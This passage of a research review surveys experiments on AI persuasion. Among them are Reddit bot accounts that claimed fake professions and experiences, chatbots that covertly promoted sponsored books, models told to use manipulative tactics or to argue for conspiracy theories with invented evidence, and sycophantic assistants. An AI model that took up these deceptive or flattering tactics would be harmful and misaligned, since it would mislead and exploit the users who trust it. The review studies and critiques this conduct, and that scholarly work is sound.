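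- OpenAI reported in early October on a campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under fake writers' names since July 2025. Most were about relations between the US and Iran, not the midterms.

Investigators often describe the reach of these operations using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
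|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat the message |
| 6 | A government changes policy, or the operation leads to other concrete action or a call for violence |

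OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is from 2024, so it can't show what newer models might achieve, but the 2026 findings describe similar trouble attracting real readers.

The scale measures how far a message travels, not whether anyone believes it. A false story could score high because a celebrity repeated it to millions of people, even if they all dismissed it. A post that convinced most readers of one small forum would still score low. A low score is therefore good evidence that an operation reached too few people to sway a national election, but we can learn little from it about how persuasive the AI's writing was.

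Better writing may do little to spread a message, since reach often depends on who shares it. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations never reach a large audience, but can have more impact if influencers or politicians share their content. Ahmed also thinks the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

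### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's secret experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is unusual because its AI accounts, which operated from November 2024 to March 2025, found an audience. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission.

The Zurich team generated comments in three ways. Some came from general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were given no personal information about the user. Others were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had previously changed people's minds in the forum. For every post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, used an AI judge to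 pick the best, and posted it after a random delay.

Jaidka and Ahmed then used a language model to classify the tactics in each comment:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93% |
| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 73% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Appealing to first-hand experience | 65% |
| Claiming a personal identity, such as a profession | 43% |

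An AI has no profession and no past, so the last two rows show deception on a large scale. In one comment, the AI wrote that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Even if every argument was sound, the comments were manipulation as well as persuasion, because readers gave weight to experiences that never happened.

Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI argued in a distinctly different way from people. They acknowledge that a comparison with human comments in the same threads would be better, since some topics may invite more sources or personal stories than others.

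They also found that many comments appealed to mental shortcuts. For example, 44% used a vivid case as if it showed how common something was. People often argue this way too, and the analysis has no human baseline for these shortcuts. It also can't show which tactics worked, because it doesn't compare comments that changed someone's view with those that didn't. The released data don't identify which comments were personalised.

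After the experiment became public, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and the company banned the accounts. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The outcry did not stop the experiment, although some accounts say it did. The researchers had already finished when they contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

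### Could successful operations go undetected?

The operations that investigators find may be the poorly executed ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed and could come to light much later. Fewer people are also looking, because the US government cut its election protection teams in 2025 and Meta and other social media companies have reduced their safety staff, though Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also set up election units. Private messaging apps are especially hard to monitor.

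The Reddit experiment illustrates this possibility. Its accounts posted for about four months in a forum whose members enjoy picking arguments apart, and the public learned about them only because the researchers disclosed the experiment, which a government would not have done. This also weakens Tadepalli's argument that the bots visible on X don't seem to persuade anyone. People notice the bots that write like bots, but a convincing one would look like any other user.

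But changing many votes in secret is much harder than changing a few. The Reddit accounts earned only about one delta, the forum's award for challenging a view, for every 13 comments. At that rate, 100,000 deltas would take 1.3 million comments, more than eight times as many posts as Alethea counted in the Doppelgänger operation. Most voters don't ask strangers to change their minds, so changing 100,000 votes would probably take far more comments. An operation that size would need many accounts, and shared habits, such as similar phrasing or posting times, could expose them.

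An operation could try to stay hidden by arguing more subtly, but that has a drawback too, since hidden arguments had almost no effect in Kalla and colleagues' eight-week experiment. It could also concentrate on a very close race, where a few hundred votes might change the result. Investigators and pollsters could easily miss an effect that small.

An influence campaign is easiest to keep secret when it targets one person. A fake expert who corresponds with a legislator's adviser needs no followers and would never register on the Breakout Scale. An adviser who discovered the deception might well keep quiet, since, as Chong points out, people who have been targeted have an incentive not to publicise it. Researchers could learn almost nothing about this kind of influence from election results or counts of fake accounts.

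## Whether AI can get people to act, buy or believe falsehoods

Most persuasion experiments measure changes in attitude after mostly accurate arguments. They don't test whether a fake expert could get a legislator's adviser to do something or to believe something untrue. In some recent experiments, AI has steered shoppers towards sponsored products, got people to sign real petitions and talked them into believing conspiracy theories. But researchers cannot ethically do participants serious harm, so people rarely had more than a few dollars at stake.

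### Steering shoppers

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five advanced models. Of the books that came up, the researchers secretly designated a random fifth as sponsored.

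| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to promote sponsored books and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

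The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot promoted books without labels, only 22.3% of participants thought it had been biased. When it also tried to hide the promotion, 14.6% did.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search engine's placement had almost no effect. Suppose that the chatbot decided the choice of a share s of shoppers and that everyone else chose at random:

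share who choose a sponsored book = s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

The value of s is about 52% for the chatbot that promoted books openly enough to reach 61.2%, and about 26% for the one that hid its aim.

The chatbots relied heavily on playing down rival books. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, which they described flatly and with caveats. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot made the alternatives look worse in this way, but the chatbots chose their own tactics, so other features of those conversations could explain the link. The chatbots rarely made things up. As with the one-sided facts about rent caps, there is still a good case for calling their method manipulation, because most of the shoppers thought they were getting neutral advice.

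Labels did little to help. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" without realising that the chatbot's advice was slanted too.

Most participants don't seem to have cared much about the book. At the end they could keep it or take $1 instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues take it as a sign of real conviction that steered shoppers kept their books about as often as everyone else, but indifference would explain this equally well. Each catalogue search gave the chatbot the five books that best matched the request, one of which was sponsored, so the sponsored book was probably about as suitable as the rest.

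The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can sway a choice between similar, cheap products, which would be worth a lot to advertisers, but we can infer little from it about whether AI could sell someone an unsuitable mortgage.

### Getting people to sign petitions

In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with canvassers, Claude succeeded in raising money for Save the Children, which suggests that AI can influence small decisions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested political behaviour more directly. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. In the persuasive conversations, the AI tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. To sign, they had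 to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group. These effects match or exceed many of those measured for face-to-face canvassing.

The AI had less effect when the requests were more demanding. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation only 8 pence more than the control group, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and they clicked 2.3 more times than the control group. The difference in clicks was no longer detectable when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

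#### Changing minds and changing behaviour

More surprisingly, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was only 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

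Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

The result for the fact-heavy instructions is more convincing. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, as in earlier studies, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points, as did leading them through a series of small commitments, at 20.6. An AI that could draw on all the strategies did best.

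Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This makes sense because a supporter of electoral reform doesn't need more facts about it but may need to be asked to sign. Findings from attitude experiments, such as the large benefit of facts and the small benefit of personalisation, may therefore not apply to campaigns that aim to get people to act.

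In this experiment, the AI mostly got sympathetic people to take a small step they had no strong reason to refuse. Signing is free and takes a minute or two, and researchers had paid everyone to have the conversation. Getting sympathetic people to act could still matter in politics, where turnout among supporters can decide an election. But the experiment doesn't show that AI can get people to act against their own views or interests.

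### Telling a model to manipulate

If manipulation gives AI special power over people, a model told to manipulate should do much better than one that simply argues its case. Google DeepMind tested this on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on public policy, investments and food supplements.

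In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and was told to use manipulative tactics. These included stirring up guilt or fear, making false promises and creating false urgency. The second group talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. The third group read one-sided cards and didn't talk to an AI.

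| Outcome | Cards | AI with orders not to deceive | AI with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Moved most of their money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated some of their bonus to a political cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked some of a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
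| Gave up some of their bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows include only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. The figures for donations and supplement trials are so close that chance could explain the differences.

Telling the AI to manipulate people changed what it wrote much more than what they did. On policy, the only subject for which the researchers counted tactics, 30.3% of its replies used manipulative ones, compared with 8.8% without that instruction, but almost the same share of people changed sides. The instruction clearly affected preferences between supplements and one measure of investment choices, but it had no clear effect on any of the decisions about real money.

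People changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. Appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired, or the AI may have used them because someone was already resisting, so these correlations can't show which tactics work.

Most of the AI's effect therefore seems to have come from ordinary one-sided argument. This is evidence against the idea that current models can use secret psychological techniques that work on almost anyone. However, the model used crude tactics from a list, and in under a third of its replies, so its results may be a poor guide to what a skilled manipulator could do, especially one that had known its target for months.

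The study's design has other limits. The cards held a few short statements, so their comparison with the AI also reflects how much more information and attention people get in a conversation. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional, so nobody had experience of them or loyalty to them. Participants could give up at most a bonus of about $3. Akbulut and colleagues matched the petition or charity to each person's final opinion, so a donation shows willingness to act on that opinion, whether or not the AI had shaped it. No ethical experiment could test the "significant harm" that the European Union's ban on manipulative AI covers.

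Results also differed between countries. Participants in India were more willing to sign, donate or pay for a supplement, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing views less often. Most persuasion experiments have used British or American participants, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Earlier work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that AI could talk believers out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade people to believe them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against that theory. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the AI to lie.

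| Model that was told to argue for the theory | Share of conversations in which it did so | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with orders to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
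| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o argued against the theories instead, belief fell by 11 to 13 points. Arguing against them therefore had no clear advantage on average over arguing for them, unless the researchers required the AI to be accurate. But it changed more people's beliefs by a large amount. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

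Models that made false claims more often were not more persuasive. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, and it persuaded people at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, but this fits the evidence from the "levers" study that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. People in the middle of a conversation have little chance to check whether a claim is true.

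Requiring accuracy helped partly because GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory when it had to stick to the facts. Even when it argued for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Its remaining influence came largely from arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Fact-checkers would struggle with this because they could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

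#### How firmly people held the new beliefs

One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

The correction generally worked well. In the experiment without safeguards, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left people 5.8 points less convinced than when they started. The researchers had to correct the lies at once, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Their correction also reached every participant and came with an admission that the AI had misled them. Someone who picked up a false belief from a chatbot at home would probably get no correction or admission.

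People were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. The largest increase from an AI that argued for a theory was 8.8 points, with Claude, and that could be due to chance. Nobody published anything, but the contrast suggests that people may say they believe something in a survey and still hesitate to endorse it publicly.

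The experiment also made persuasion easier for AI, because participants chose theories they were unsure about and their average belief began near the middle of the scale. Changing a firm opinion would be harder, as would getting someone to give up money or a friendship for the theory. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users were harder to persuade, so using AI often doesn't necessarily make people more gullible.

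### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

People who warn about dependence assume that users will stop checking an adviser that seems reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

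| The participant's view before the fifth conversation | Learned the right answer after each conversation? | Adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right | Adopted the AI's answer if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers came to rely less on a bad adviser, although 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after it made four mistakes in a row. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.

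The last two rows are the most worrying, because these participants were right and on average 95% sure of it. When they had no feedback, the AI still talked almost half of them out of the right answer, even though it had been wrong in every earlier conversation. People often ask chatbots about careers, diets or relationships, where they may never find out whether the advice was good.

People also had high trust in the AI from the first conversation and lost it only when they learned of mistakes, rather than building it up as Rushing's account of the busy politician would suggest. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers and gave everyone feedback, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human. By the fifth conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90%, and one that had been wrong half the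 time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants got only about half of the questions right, no better than chance, so someone who knew little physics had good reason to listen to a fluent explanation. Confidence offered some protection against false answers. Combining all the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful with true answers than with false ones when people were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more successful when they were 50% confident.

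Three of the four experiments used psychology students, nothing depended on their answers, and the rules forbade them from looking anything up. Someone deciding whether to have an operation could search for other sources or ask a doctor. The results show how people respond when they can't check, but not how often they would fail to check when they could and it mattered to them.

### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of persuasion leading people to act against their own interests. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months befriending or romancing a victim online, then persuade them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts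 within four years. That total doesn't measure AI's contribution, because the business was already enormous before chatbots became a central tool in 2024.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to draft replies to victims' messages, polish their own writing or translate it into languages such as Arabic and Spanish. The insiders had not seen AI run an entire scam, partly because trafficked workers were still cheaper.

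#### More victims or better persuasion?

Most of these uses increase the number of people a syndicate can target. A simple formula separates this from persuasive skill:

victims = people contacted × share who reply × share of those who pay

Suppose a worker who could manage 30 conversations can manage 90 with AI. If the same share of people pay, the number of victims triples even though the AI is no more persuasive than the worker. Better translation also lets the worker reach people they couldn't talk to before. AI may also raise the last two shares by making messages more fluent or more sympathetic, but the interviews don't measure that.

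Gressel and colleagues compared AI and human persuasion in a separate experiment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages every day with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added typing errors and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

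The result is worrying but rests on a difference of about six people, which could be due to chance. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal jobs, so they lacked a professional scammer's experience and pressure to succeed. The AI's advantage may have come largely from effort, because it was always attentive and received most of the volunteers' messages. Installing a free app is also very different from transferring savings. A larger test could compare AI with experienced fundraisers or salespeople and give everyone the same request.

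Even without greater skill, AI could make fraud much worse, because fraud can do serious harm at success rates too low for a political campaign to be effective. A campaign that wins over one person in every 10,000 it contacts has probably wasted its money. A scammer with the same success rate who contacts 100,000 people has ten victims, any of whom might lose their life savings.

Scammers also don't need to persuade just anyone, because they look for people who seem lonely, trusting and well off, and drop those who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. The fake platform helps convince victims too, by showing them early profits and often letting them withdraw real money. The syndicates have their most skilled human staff ask for large sums, because they consider that stage too important to leave to a machine.

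## Influence through everyday use: flattery, companionship and slanted answers

Most people open a chatbot for a summary, a draft or some advice, and don't expect an argument. If dependence is the main danger, AI influences people most during these everyday uses, which contests with debaters don't test. Other researchers have tested summaries with a political lean, writing tools that suggest one-sided sentences, and chatbots that flatter people or act like a friend. Some of these shifted opinions about as much as an open argument does, at least for a few minutes, but hardly any of the experiments lasted more than a month.

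### Summaries that lean one way

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries taken from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for an ordinary, liberal or conservative version. The GPT-4o summaries were all factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

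| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The ordinary summaries moved opinion by the equivalent of 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound bigger than it is. The label changes only because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5 on the study's original scale.

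The result is also a little shaky. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect of the ordinary summaries, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. An effect in the whole sample must exist in at least one group, so the true figure may well be smaller than 0.10. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral either, so the comparison shows that the two sources lean differently but not how far either is from the middle. The liberal summaries are better evidence that framing works, because they moved all three groups by about 0.2.

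Even a small effect is interesting here because nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. It also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when UK adults talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. GPT-4o moved people towards whichever position it was instructed to hold, although it was not instructed to persuade them. When it had no assigned position, it moved people towards "not far enough".

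Slanted summaries can affect purchases too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive.

A company could also introduce a slant on purpose. Shu and colleagues mention that xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Those posts were crude enough to be obvious, but users would find it much harder to notice a slant that moved them 2.5 points through a careful choice of true facts.

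### Writing with a biased assistant

The effects are larger when AI suggests what to write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could insert with a keypress. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. That is about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, as much as many openly persuasive chatbots achieve. The effect was weaker in another group, who read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

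About 30% of the people who had the assistant never accepted a suggestion, yet their opinions shifted too. People are most likely to reject suggestions they dislike, so this group probably favoured testing less than average at the start. If so, comparing them with people who wrote unaided understates how far their opinions moved.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the opinions of those without one didn't change. Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

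Warnings about the bias didn't reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This is surprising because general warnings roughly halved the effect of political chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Perhaps people who know a chatbot has an agenda can argue back, while someone in the middle of a sentence mostly wants to finish it. The researchers also split participants across four topics and several groups, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

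Williams-Ceci suggests several reasons why writing might change minds. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or work out what they think from their own words. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind. If the last explanation is right, the effect might disappear within hours, as people remember other arguments. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so they can't tell whether it does.

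The finding doesn't depend on one model or topic. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. But in all these experiments the researchers biased the assistant and chose a topic where the bias mattered, whereas people mostly use autocomplete for routine writing, such as emails about meetings.

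### Why hidden arguments did so little over eight weeks

These results seem to conflict with the field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, in which a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary use moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Most of the conflict disappears once exposure and fading are taken into account:

average effect = immediate effect × share of users who see the slant × share of the effect that lasts

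Shu and colleagues' ordinary summaries had an immediate effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and everyone in that group had to read them. Suppose that only a third of users ever asked about the subject, and that 40% of the effect survived until the final survey, about as much as lasted a month in the "levers" study:

0.14 × 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.02

So a slanted answer could work as well as it did in the laboratory and still have a smaller average effect than Kalla and colleagues found.

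It was also harder to change people's minds with the hidden arguments, because the chatbot always opposed the user's existing view, while few people have a view of a 1919 strike that they feel they must defend. The chatbot's users were also reading arguments, and in the autocomplete experiment, reading arguments had less effect than writing with autocomplete suggestions.

A model's usual lean could matter more to public opinion than the hidden arguments did, because it pushes everyone in the same direction. Arguments against each user's own view push supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so much of their effect on the overall balance cancels out.

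Users who notice bad answers may not suspect a motive. Jones and colleagues tested an AI that had instructions to mislead participants. After four conversations in which the AI was always wrong and participants had seen the right answers, participants rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations.

To test the dependence view properly, researchers would need to give people an assistant with a consistent slant on a subject they use it for every week, such as their health or investments, and record how often they check its answers in the first month and again after a year.

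### Flattery

A sycophantic model shifts towards the user's position, rather than drawing the user towards its own as a slanted answer does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. That is a poor record for an adviser, though the models would look better on a random sample of posts, because in the posts the researchers chose, a model could err only by being too kind.

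Two experiments tested how this affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and saw a single AI response. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation about a real conflict in their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI or one more likely to disagree. The table shows the difference between the two AIs' effects on scales from 1 to 7.

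| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

For people's own conflicts, these differences equal about 17 and 8 points on a 0–100 scale. The 17-point difference is larger than most effects in persuasion experiments, and the AI produced it just by agreeing with people.

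However, Cheng and colleagues compared two AIs without a group that thought about the conflict alone. The less agreeable AI may have caused part of the gap by persuading people to apologise, just as each chatbot in the election experiments accounted for only about half of the gap between groups. The researchers also asked what people intended to do but didn't check whether anyone apologised. They deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was right, and opinions about such conflicts are easier to change.

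#### Why people go back to flatterers

Participants rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", according to The Transmitter's report on the study, which *Science* published in March 2026. This may be because the models had told them they were right.

Developers commonly train models on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly. This gives companies an incentive to build flattering models, even if none of them sets out to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic". Frantzi and colleagues quote the company's admission that the model had reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended".

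#### Whether flattery helps AI persuade

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the participant was more strongly associated with success than any other strategy they examined. Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions.

Neither result settles the question. An AI has more opportunities to compliment someone who is already starting to agree, so persuasion could have caused the flattery in Jones and colleagues' conversations. Nearly every conversation in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment was sycophantic, so there were almost no others to compare them with. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear the same case from either a flattering AI or a plain-spoken one.

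Flattery alone would be a poor way to move people towards a chosen belief, because it strengthens whatever they already think. If a husband and wife each describe their quarrel to the same sycophantic chatbot, both may come away more certain that they were right. The quarrel may well get worse, but the chatbot has moved them in opposite directions.

### Companions

Using AI for company is common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than dedicated companion apps.

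A survey like this can't show what the habit does to people, because if heavy users are lonelier, loneliness may have led them to chatbots. The same problem affects the best-known finding of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels of each at the start. But the participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month might chat more for that reason.

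Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on any subject they liked, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks, so most people did little more than the study required. One would expect heavier or growing use of something highly addictive, although a few people averaged far more, up to nearly 28 minutes a day.

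#### Growing attachment without any clear benefit

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial, with the 2,028 people they had surveyed. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

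At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but people had become more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month, though mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People who had talked to a warm version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately warm versions generally had the strongest effects, and the warmest one seems to have put some people off.

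The researchers found no difference between users of the warm and cold versions in loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of becoming dependent, meaning that they wanted the AI more while liking it less. That label is too strong, because a quarter of people would fall into this group if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm version was combined with personal conversations.

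The trial found one change in belief relevant to persuasion. After a month, people who had talked to warm versions were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious or has feelings. The researchers found no such effect in people who had only one conversation, and concluded that the effect requires repeated contact. That may be right, but they questioned the second group a month after the conversation, when any effect could have worn off. The warm versions had also claimed to have emotions and experiences throughout, so participants had heard claims directly relevant to the belief that changed.

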